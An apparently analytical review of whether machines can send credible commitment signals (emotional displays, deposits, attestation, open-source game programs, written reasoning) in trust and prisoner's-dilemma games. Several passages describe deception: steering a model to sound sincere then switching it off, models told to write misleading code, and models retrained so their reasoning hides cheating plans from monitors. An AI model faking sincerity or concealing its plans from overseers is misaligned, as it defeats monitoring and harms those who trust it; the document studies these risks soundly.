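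Empathy and costly signals also work against each other. Ramsey and Deem point out that models of apology need a limit on the cost of an apology, or honest people will not apologise, and they suggest that empathy provides this limit by making victims more lenient. But leniency lowers the cost for fakers too. In the 20-round example, where victims could not spot a fake, an apology had to cost more than 2 to discourage fakers and less than 38 to be worthwhile for an honest person. Empathy would help keep the cost below 38, but it would not stop a lenient victim from accepting an apology that cost less than 2.

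## Emotional displays by robots and language models

A human cheat who wants to look sorry has to use a face that usually shows what he feels. A machine's designer can write one rule for when an animated face looks sorry and another for when the program cheats, and can change either without changing the other. In Frank's theory, guilt links a person's blush to his conduct, but a machine's smile may have no such link to what the machine does. An operator chose the gestures of DeSteno's robot, for example.

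People take notice of a program's smile, even though a program that cheats can display one as easily as a program that cooperates. We should therefore expect both to smile, and a partner who knows this should ignore the smile.

### Virtual faces in a dilemma

de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, had 40 people play 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against Ethan, a computer character with an animated face. Ethan always defected in the first round and then copied whatever the participant had done in the round before. Only his expressions differed. For half of the design he looked joyful when both players had cooperated and regretful when he had defected against a cooperator. In the competitive version he looked joyful after exploiting the participant and regretful after mutual cooperation, as if he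 had missed a chance.

Participants cooperated in 44.6 per cent of rounds with the first Ethan and 23.8 per cent with the second. The difference was statistically significant, though the sample was small and individuals varied a lot. Both versions used the same two expressions, so people were responding to when he smiled, not just to a pleasant face.

The researchers call their explanation reverse appraisal. An emotion arises when someone judges an event against his goals, so an observer who sees the event and the emotion can infer the goals. Someone who smiles after a fair exchange presumably wanted one. If this is right, a plain statement of the same judgement should work as well as a facial expression. To test this, they had 926 people imagine a first round with Ethan and rate from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate in the next. Ethan reacted with a facial expression, a typed sentence,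 both or neither. For regret, the sentence was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it".

| Ethan's reaction | None | Face | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after mutual cooperation | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Regret after mutual cooperation | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Joy after exploiting the participant | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Regret after exploiting the participant | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

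Joy after exploitation made no difference, perhaps because people had already learned what to expect from the defection. In the other three cases, the typed sentence changed expectations about as much as the face did. This is hard to reconcile with Frank's view that people trust faces because facial expressions can't be fully controlled, since anyone can type a sentence. Regret after cheating worked here as an apology that the faker in the previous section could repeat every round without giving anything up.

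In a further experiment, 145 students played 15 rounds and, after Ethan reacted, reported how he seemed to view the outcome. His joy and regret after mutual cooperation affected the students' choices through their beliefs about whether the outcome suited him. His regret after exploitation affected their choices through their belief that he blamed himself.

People therefore mistakenly attributed different goals to two versions of a character that played by the same rule. This did them no harm, because Ethan reciprocated cooperation. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, someone who always cooperates with him earns 4 in every round after the first, and someone who always defects earns 2. But a designer could give the same regretful face to a program that always defects.

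*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* formalises how people combine a partner's moves and expressions to infer how much the partner cares about others' payoffs. Ethan's moves followed the same rule whichever expressions he showed, so someone who knew that rule would have learned nothing from his face. Participants probably judged him by what they had learned from human faces.

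### Bargaining with machines

Displays can also help in negotiations where the parties partly agree. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people watched an AI's emotional reactions before bargaining, inferred what it wanted, and reached agreements that served both sides better. An android that showed intense joy was harder to read than a character on a screen, apparently because people found it eerie. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether people treat warmth or dominance from a machine as they would from a person. It proposes testing this by keeping the negotiator's manner constant and varying only whether people face a human or an AI.

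In their own experiment, Keskin and colleagues had 66 people each negotiate with a humanoid robot under two conditions. In one, the robot read faces with a fixed program, and in the other it kept learning the person's expressions as they talked. The robot got better deals for itself and drew more concessions when it kept learning, while participants' own results did not change significantly.

People could exploit the robot's rule by looking displeased, whether or not they would refuse the offer. The robot sets a target, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how good a deal to seek. One part of the calculation adds A² × E to the value of its last offer. E is positive when the person's expression has changed for the better and negative when it has changed for the worse. A, which runs from 0.25 to 0.75, measures how often the person changes course after the robot does. Suppose a scowl makes E equal to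 −0.2. At the start of the negotiation, when A is 0.5, the scowl lowers the robot's target by 0.05. For a highly responsive person, with A at 0.75, it would lower the target by 0.11. The rule gives expressions less weight as the deadline approaches.

Anger has mixed results when language models bargain with each other. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) assigned different emotions to models playing buyers and sellers. Sellers made steep concessions to angry buyers, but those buyers rarely reached an agreement. Happy buyers closed more deals on worse terms. Anger can therefore save a buyer less overall. Suppose an angry buyer saves $30 per deal but closes a deal in only two of ten negotiations, while a happy buyer saves $10 per deal and closes seven. The angry buyer saves an average of $6 per negotiation, and the happy buyer saves $7.

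The anger may have been an accurate signal in this setting, because a seller who expected an angry buyer to walk away would often have been right. The same conditioning shaped both the buyer's tone and its bargaining, as the feeling of anger does in Frank's theory. But the buyer's operator could also tell it to sound furious and accept any price below a limit.

### Language models that look at faces

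de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, put language models in the participant's seat. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against what the researchers described as a person from an online pool. Both players got 5 points if they cooperated and 3 if they defected, and a lone defector got 7 while the cooperator got 2. A script chose the opponent's moves. One script, "extortion", cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while never letting it earn more. The other, "generosity", always rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection. The researchers also told the model whether the opponent had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation.

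After each round, the model saw an uncaptioned picture of the opponent's face. The cooperative and competitive opponents' expressions followed the same pattern as Ethan's, except that both opponents also looked angry after the model exploited them. A third opponent kept a neutral face throughout.

The first study used three older models that answer without extended reasoning: Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each played 702 games. In an analysis that combined the models with human players from an earlier experiment, players cooperated 54.6 per cent of the time when their opponent showed cooperative faces and 43.6 per cent when it showed competitive ones. Each additional time a player cooperates, the opponent gains 3 or 4 points if its own moves stay the same. An opponent that showed cooperative faces instead of competitive ones would then gain about 7 to 9 points over 20 rounds without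 giving anything up.

The second study used three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played 180 games. The faces had no overall effect on the models' cooperation. The models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous opponents and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. The table gives effect sizes, which are roughly the share of the variation in cooperation that each factor explains, leaving out the variation explained by the other factors.

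| Player | Opponent's strategy | Reputation | Facial expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |

The contrast between generations is less sharp than it first looks. Faces had little effect on Claude 3.5 either, and Gemini was the most responsive in both generations. The second study had about a quarter as many games, so it was less able to detect small effects. The reasoning models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in separate runs, and asking a model to explain its decisions can change them. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training and size, so the researchers do not attribute the change to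 reasoning alone.

Before each round, the reasoning models rated how likely the opponent was to cooperate. The opponent's facial expressions still clearly affected these ratings (an effect size of 0.102), but the models gave the expressions little weight when choosing. In one explanation, Claude 4.6 wrote that a sad face after a defection "suggests genuine remorse", but that it had to punish the defection anyway. That choice was sound, and there was no remorse, since the researchers had scripted both the defection and the face. Such explanations may not reflect how a model actually reached its choice.

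In a "harmony game", where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, the older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, and their explanations often mentioned matching the opponent. The reasoning models always cooperated. The older models may therefore have cooperated with smiling opponents partly because they tended to match an opponent's tone, a tendency any opponent could exploit.

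By the middle of a 20-round game, a player knows how the opponent has played and has little need to read his face. Frank's theory is about strangers without a record, and faces may matter more there. Gemini 3's last move against generous opponents of unknown reputation gives a hint. It cooperated in eight games out of ten when the face had been cooperative, in all ten when it had been neutral, and in two when it had been competitive. Cooperation was therefore lower with the competitive face, but no higher with the cooperative face than with the neutral one. Ten games per condition are too few to rely on.

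Of six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, only Gemma 4 responded to the expressions, mainly when it had no information about the opponent's reputation. Some of the others may have been unable to make out the faces.

### Emotions as directions inside a model

The machines discussed so far can display emotions without any corresponding internal state, but a language model might have one. It processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that distinguishes angry text from other text, then shift the activations in that direction while the model runs, a technique called activation steering.

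*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that such directions are consistent across layers, datasets and languages, and that steering changes the emotion in text the model rewrites. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and steering worked in the expected direction in all of them. These results concern how models represent and express emotion, but the commitment model requires a state that also changes behavior.

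Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small language models toward six emotions while the models made choices in games that included the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. They took a direction for each emotion from descriptions of real events and added it in the middle third of each model's layers. They then measured how far the answers moved, as a share of the possible range, and how far they moved the way research on people would predict.

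The answers changed a lot, but mostly not as people's would. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, emotion directions shifted answers by about 37 per cent of the range on average. Random directions shifted them by about as much, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of an effect specific to emotion. The net shift in the expected direction is better evidence, at 4 to 6 per cent for emotions and less than 1 per cent for random directions. It was largest for responders in the ultimatum game, where one model's answers shifted by about a third of the range. Gemma 3 models changed their answers about as much as many other models did, but with almost no human-like pattern.

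Lin and colleagues also tested whether steering a model towards an emotion made it pick that emotion's name when asked how it felt. They steered one layer at a time in the Qwen2.5 models. At the best strength, this worked for anger and happiness in 29 of 88 layers, but for fear in only seven. Some of the steering directions may therefore represent the named emotion poorly. When models were allowed to reason step by step, 18 of 23 changed their answers more.

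In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) divided emotion into three scales: how pleasant it is, how intense it is, and how much in control the person feels. They altered internal features for each scale in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and reported changes in its reasoning, safety and how it carried out multi-step tasks. Stronger emotion did not always have a stronger effect, and small biases built up from one step to the next.

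A direction for altruism, which is not an emotion, has given a clearer result. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived it from a game in which one player decides how much to give another. In a trust game, the unaltered model invested 16.4 per cent of its money. Pushing it towards altruism raised this to 43.2 per cent, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The direction also affected contributions to a public good. This resembles a general disposition to be generous, but the model was the investor in the trust game, and we would want to know what it did as a trustee who could keep everything.

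None of this shows whether a model feels anything, but Frank's theory doesn't depend on that. An internal state that made a model return a trustor's money when it would gain more by keeping it would serve the same function as guilt, whether or not the model felt it. Feeling guilty would not help the trustor if the model still kept the money.

The experiments leave out much of what guilt does in that theory. The researchers induced the state, whereas the theory requires guilt to arise on its own when a person is tempted to cheat, to outweigh the gain from cheating, and to be visible to others. Lin and colleagues measured choices, and *Emotions Where Art Thou* studied expression, but neither tested whether one naturally occurring state produces both a visible sign and the later choice.

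Steering also creates a new way to cheat. If a developer found a direction that makes a model both sound sincere and return money, whoever runs the model could add it while the model makes a promise and remove it before the model decides whether to pay. A person cannot switch off his guilt between making a promise and being tempted to break it. So even if a machine's display and its conduct had a common cause, the operator could produce the display without the conduct.

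### Whether the display predicts what the machine does

Some models cooperate when a selfish player would not. In the 2026 experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of its last rounds with generous opponents, although defecting would have earned it 7 points instead of 5 and nobody could have retaliated. GPT-5.2 defected in all 90, including games in which it rated the opponent very likely to cooperate. But the points were worth nothing to the models, so Claude lost nothing by cooperating. A test of whether a disposition to cooperate binds a model would need to put someone's real money at stake, such as that of a client for whom the model bargains.

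These tendencies also vary with the setting. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. In the last of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time, while the Gemini 3 models always defected. Yet the Gemini 3 model that de Melo and colleagues used cooperated in 55 of its 90 last rounds with generous opponents. Affonso cautions that the Claude models may have cooperated because they failed to reason backwards from the end of the game, rather than because they valued cooperation for its own sake.

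A new version of a language model can behave differently while its emotional display stays the same, whereas a person's conscience and blush at least belong to the same body. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's "Mini" line fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. A company that replaced one with the other could keep the same friendly face and greeting, and customers who had learned to trust that face would have no warning of the change.

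A machine's display meets the second condition only if it predicts the machine's later behavior, which none of these studies measured. The virtual faces and pictures were scripted, the robot mainly read people's expressions, and no partner in the steering experiments had to judge the model from what it displayed.

Researchers could use the trust game from the first section to test whether a system's emotional displays predict repayment. They would let many different systems talk freely with a trustor, since a thousand copies of one model may all share the same character. They would record how much guilt, warmth or regret each system showed, then let each decide once, in private, whether to return the trustor's money. Suppose that half of the systems return 4 euros and the other half keep everything. The trustor needs a three-in-four chance of repayment, so a warm manner gives him reason to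 send the money only if warmth is more than three times as common among systems that repay as among those that don't.

Researchers could also test directly whether a machine's warm manner and its repayments have a common cause, which they can hardly do with people. They could weaken the internal state that seems to produce the manner and see whether repayments fall too. If only one declines, the two have separate causes, and a designer can change one without the other.

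Finally, they would have to let someone try to fake the warmth. They could pay a second team to build systems that show the same warmth but keep the money, and then run the game again with those systems included. Warmth could predict repayment well in the first round only because nobody had yet had a reason to imitate it.

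## Deposits, attested code and other signals a machine could send

The owner of a trading program can put money at risk instead of giving the program an apologetic face. Suppose two programs play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0. Each owner first lodges a deposit of 3 with a third party, who keeps it if that owner's program defects. Against a cooperator, a program then earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns nothing by cooperating and loses 1 by defecting. Without the deposit, defecting would gain a program 2 in either case, so any deposit above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other program does.

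Burning 3 in public would not have this effect, because it lowers every payoff by 3 and defecting still gains 2. An owner who plans to cheat can also burn the money as easily as an honest one.

A deposit works even on a program with nothing like a conscience, as long as the program or its owner acts to avoid losing the money. It is an objective commitment, like the bet that Schelling's house buyer makes. The partner has to see that the money is there and know under what conditions the holder will keep it. Both owners have to make a deposit, because an owner without one still earns 6 by cheating an owner who has made one.

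An owner could fake a deposit by pledging the same money several times. If he pledges the same 3 for ten deals at once and cheats in all of them, he gains 20 and loses 3. The holder also has to find out who defected. If the holder catches only half of all defectors, the deposit has to be above 4 to deter cheating. If the holder also wrongly punishes one honest player in ten, it has to be above 5, and honest players lose about 0.5 per deal on average. Deposits therefore suit dealings where anyone can check what happened, such as whether a payment arrived. They are less suitable for a program that gives advice, because its client may never learn whether the advice was honest.

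### Agreements with compensation

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) examines whether agreements of this kind could spread by evolution. In its model, a proposer pays to arrange an agreement and cooperates if the partner accepts it. A partner who accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation. If the partner refuses, the two don't play.

Fake committers accept the agreement and defect anyway. Suppose that arranging an agreement costs 1, compensation is 3, and anyone who refuses earns 2 by working alone. When two proposers meet, only one pays for the agreement, so they average 3.5. A proposer who meets a fake earns nothing from the game, pays 1 and receives 3 in compensation, which leaves 2, while the fake keeps 3. Two fakes both defect and earn 2 each. In a population split evenly between the two types, proposers average 2.75 and fakes 2.5. If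 compensation were only 2.5, proposers would average 2.5 and fakes 2.75.

Han and colleagues find that compensation generally has to be roughly the cost of arranging the agreement plus the cost of cooperating, which comes to 3 here. Raising it further makes little difference.

Compensation does not deter free-riders, because they keep every agreement that others arrange but never arrange one themselves. A free-rider earns 4 from a proposer, who is left with 3 after the cost of arranging the agreement, but two free-riders defect against each other and earn 2 each. When proposers and free-riders are equally common, proposers do better only if arranging an agreement costs less than about 1.33. If proposers insist on sharing the cost, agreements remain worthwhile up to a cost of 4.

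Free-riders who accept agreements but don't propose them can also be useful. According to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, proposers need them as allies to isolate defectors if the proposers don't know beforehand who will accept. Proposers who do know others' intentions can establish themselves without these allies. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* found that a large arrangement cost does less harm in repeated games, because one agreement covers several rounds.

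All of this depends on someone forcing cheats to pay compensation. If proposers collect it only half the time, it has to be twice as large to deter cheating equally well. *Words are not Wind* (2023) raises the same concern about enforcement and instead studies public joint promises backed by reputation, which don't help strangers.

An agreement also has to state exactly what counts as keeping it. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players leave the game after committing. This made players more willing to commit, but once committing had even a small cost, most players left, so cooperation almost disappeared. They then added a reward for keeping the commitment. When only cooperators received it, fake committers became rare as the reward grew. When anyone who did not defect could receive it, some players committed, left and collected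 the reward, though this looser rule could still leave the population better off if leaving had a high payoff. A program whose contract only forbids cheating could similarly cancel every deal and get its deposit back.

### Proving which program is running

A partner may also want to know which program he is dealing with. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, the chip takes a short fingerprint of the program, called a hash, and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip has. The partner then compares the hash with the one he expects. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how users can check a language model this way before sending it private data. It cites tests in which the protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent.

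Cryptographers can also prove mathematically that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. The partner then does not have to trust the chip's maker, but for a large model the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

Both methods identify the code without revealing its disposition. A fingerprint is useful to a trustor only if someone has already studied a program with the same fingerprint. Suppose a model returned the money in 950 of 1,000 test rounds of the trust game. Attestation lets a trustor who has never dealt with this model rely on that record. A 95 per cent chance of repayment is well above the 75 per cent he needs.

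The fingerprint would have to cover the model's instructions too, and even then the wording of a request can change how the model behaves. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time on average. A trustor who relies on a test record therefore needs to know whether the testers described the game the way he does.

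Researchers have demonstrated attacks on this kind of hardware, but an owner can mislead a partner without one. He can have an honest program attested while it negotiates, then use a different one when it is time to pay. Attestation commits him to paying only if the attested program controls the payment, for instance because it alone holds the key to the account.

The same hardware lets a program commit to deleting information it has inspected. Someone buying information wants to see it before he pays, but once he has seen it he has no reason to pay. Schlegel and Sun suggest that a buyer's program could inspect the information in the sealed area and delete it if the two sides do not agree on a price. The seller would have no reason to believe a human buyer who promised to forget what he had read.

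### Programs that read each other

Attestation could also support a stronger arrangement, in which each program reads the other's code before choosing. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described this in 2004 and used the term "program equilibrium" for a stable outcome, in which neither owner could earn more by submitting a different program.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give Tennenholtz's CliqueBot as an example. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 4 each. An owner who submits any other program against a CliqueBot gets at most 2, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

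CliqueBot is like a green beard that nobody can wear without helping others who have one. Copies of CliqueBot recognise each other by the whole program, including the instruction to cooperate, so a copy that changes that instruction is no longer recognised. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that CliqueBot also rejects programs that behave exactly as it does but have differently formatted code.

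A more flexible program, FairBot, looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then by the theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of it would make both programs cooperate, so the condition holds and the statement can be proved. A cheat cannot exploit a FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

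Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, identify two practical obstacles to predicting a machine's behaviour from its code. No general method can determine how every possible program will behave. Most modern systems are also neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent cannot interpret. A partner who saw all the numbers in a language model would therefore learn little about whether it returns money.

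Partial information can still help cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that learn something about each other without seeing the full code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much evolved. Dekel and colleagues found something similar for people who sometimes observe each other's preferences.

Language models can read ordinary code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced the class names with meaningless ones, and 84 per cent after they scrambled almost every name in the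 code. If its errors were equally common for programs that cooperated throughout and programs that didn't, its accuracy would exceed the 75 per cent that conditional cooperators needed in the earlier example.

But nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader, and a program that began defecting in the eleventh round would count as cooperative. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Only the deceptive copies often wrote code designed to mislead an opponent. They took some advantage of the cooperative copies but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

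The long-run result depended on the game. In a simulation of evolution based on the payoffs, populations of either cooperative or deceptive copies could be stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, plain payoff maximisers displaced both. The models also relied less on reading code as they gained experience of their opponents, so these results are weaker evidence about strangers who meet once.

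### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Two programs that cannot read each other's code may still predict that they will make the same choice, for instance because they run on the same language model. Suppose both are set to cooperate, and if one switches to defecting, the other also switches with probability b. A program that switches then gets an average of 2b + 6(1 − b) = 6 − 4b. If b is above one half, this is less than the 4 it would get if both cooperated.

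Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should consider what its choice indicates about the other agent's choice, while under causal decision theory it should consider only what its choice causes. Since one program's choice does not affect the other's, a program that follows causal decision theory would defect even against an exact copy of itself.

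In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for their similarity to the other player, then had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent but never at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose somewhat randomly at every score.

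The source of the score had little effect on most models' decisions. The researchers told the models that the score measured agreement on a test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire or a hard academic exam, or on random dice rolls and coin tosses. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated the random scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 per cent.

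The models were also poor judges of how similar they were to each other. Each model read another's answers and explanations, without seeing its own answers, and rated how alike the two models were. Different models often gave different answers on the hard exam but still rated each other as highly similar. The models almost always defected when Kundu and colleagues gave them similarity scores based on how often their exam answers agreed, but cooperated much more when the scores came from their own ratings. They gave lower ratings when they saw each other's answers without the explanations.

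A similarity score does not bind a model to anything. Most of the models that cooperated seem to have done so because they expected to gain from it, since their written reasoning regularly appealed to their own payoff. This leaves them open to exploitation. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even though it was highly similar to the other models on moral and personality questions. A model that trusted such a score would cooperate with GPT-5.4 mini and get nothing. Someone could also deliberately train a model to cheat while answering the questionnaires as other models do. A score based on how models choose when they could gain by cheating would be harder to fake than one based on personality questions.

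### Messages and contracts that models only read about

Cobben and colleagues also added messages, contracts, penalties, payments or a mediator to their scenarios. These were only described in the prompt, so the experiment tested how models respond to reading about a commitment. Without any of them, the six models in this part chose the action best for both sides together 62 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side raised this by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3.

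In the game of Chicken, messages and contracts led to more crashes. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but the worst outcome is a crash. Both models went straight in 6 per cent of cases without messages or contracts, 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Models often went straight after reading that the other driver would swerve.

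A selfish player who believes the assurance should do this, because in Chicken, unlike in an assurance game, learning that the other side will cooperate is a reason to take advantage. Announcing a commitment to a partner who remains free to choose can therefore be worse than saying nothing. A contract that actually bound both drivers to swerve would have prevented every crash.

### Written reasoning as a leak

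Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may be the closest machine equivalent of a blush. It helps the model work out an answer and, like the expressions in Frank's account, did not arise to persuade anyone. A reader may also learn from it what the model is about to do.

Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning is informative. Cobben and colleagues used another model to classify 12,255 pieces of reasoning from four models. Arguments about everyone's welfare were more common when the outcome was best for both sides, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were more common when it was not. This is partly to be expected, since the reasoning often supports the choice that follows, and it does not show that the written argument caused the choice.

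A reader can learn from what a model writes about its plans only while nothing rewards the model for how that writing looks. Suppose that half of 100 models return a trustor's money and half plan to keep it, and that 40 of the 50 cheats write down their plan. A trustor who deals only with the other 60 models gets his money back 83 per cent of the time, which is enough to make trust worthwhile. If developers then retrain the 40 until they stop writing about cheating, and this changes only what they write, all 100 models look honest and the trustor gets his money back only half the time.

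A developer can avoid rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning by hiding the reasoning from the people or programs that grade its answers. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see the reasoning during training, but also that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. So hiding the reasoning may not be enough to keep it readable. One possible reason is that a more capable model can solve a problem while writing down less of its thinking.

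A blush is visible to the person deciding whether to trust, but a customer sees a model's reasoning only if the company running the model chooses to show it. The company could also show an edited version. The customer would need proof that the text was complete and came from the model he was dealing with, which attestation might provide.

### Copies, retraining and swaps

Copies of a program are identical, so what testers learn about one copy applies to all the others run under the same conditions, whereas testing one person's honesty reveals little about anyone else's. A trustor could also test a machine thousands of times before dealing with it, which he could never do with a human stranger.

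Exact copying also helps cheats. Anyone who finds out how to make one copy of a program betray its partner can use the same method on every other copy. An owner can also test many versions of a program for honesty and keep whichever one passes, whether or not it is honest. Once owners select programs this way, the test predicts conduct less well than before.

Manson and colleagues describe an arms race between cheats and their partners, which retraining speeds up. Human faces change over many generations, but a developer can adjust a model's manner and try again within weeks. People who judge machines would have to update their tests just as often.

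An owner can also replace a program after a partner has inspected it. If the inspected program returns the trustor's money 95 per cent of the time and a replacement would keep it, the trustor should send the money only if the chance of a swap is below about 21 per cent. More testing of the original program cannot reduce this risk, but attestation at the moment of payment could. A deposit could too, because the owner loses it whichever program cheats.

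### Signals from the developer

Customers often judge a system by the company behind it, but a company can be sincere and still misjudge how its system behaves. A company may also plan to replace an honest system next month.

*Decoding Intentions* (Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, 2023) discusses how governments and companies can use costly signals to make their intentions about AI credible. One way is to tie their hands, for instance with a public pledge that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. This works like a deposit, because a company loses something only if it breaks its word. Another way is to accept a cost they cannot recover. This is closer to burning money, so it reveals something only if a careless company would find the expense less worthwhile than a careful one would.

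*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises models in which AI developers race each other and choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. For some combinations of speed and risk, skipping precautions spreads although everyone would be better off if all took them, while for others the faster and riskier course is better for everyone. Punishing every developer who skips precautions reduces harm in the first case but holds back useful work in the second. Punishing only those who had voluntarily promised to take precautions reduces unsafe conduct in the first case and largely avoids holding back useful work in the second.

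Such a promise binds because someone can punish the developer for breaking it, so outsiders have to be able to see whether the developer took the promised precautions. A developer could fake compliance by taking them only where inspectors look. Even if it takes them all, a customer still has to find out whether the developer's system will return his money.
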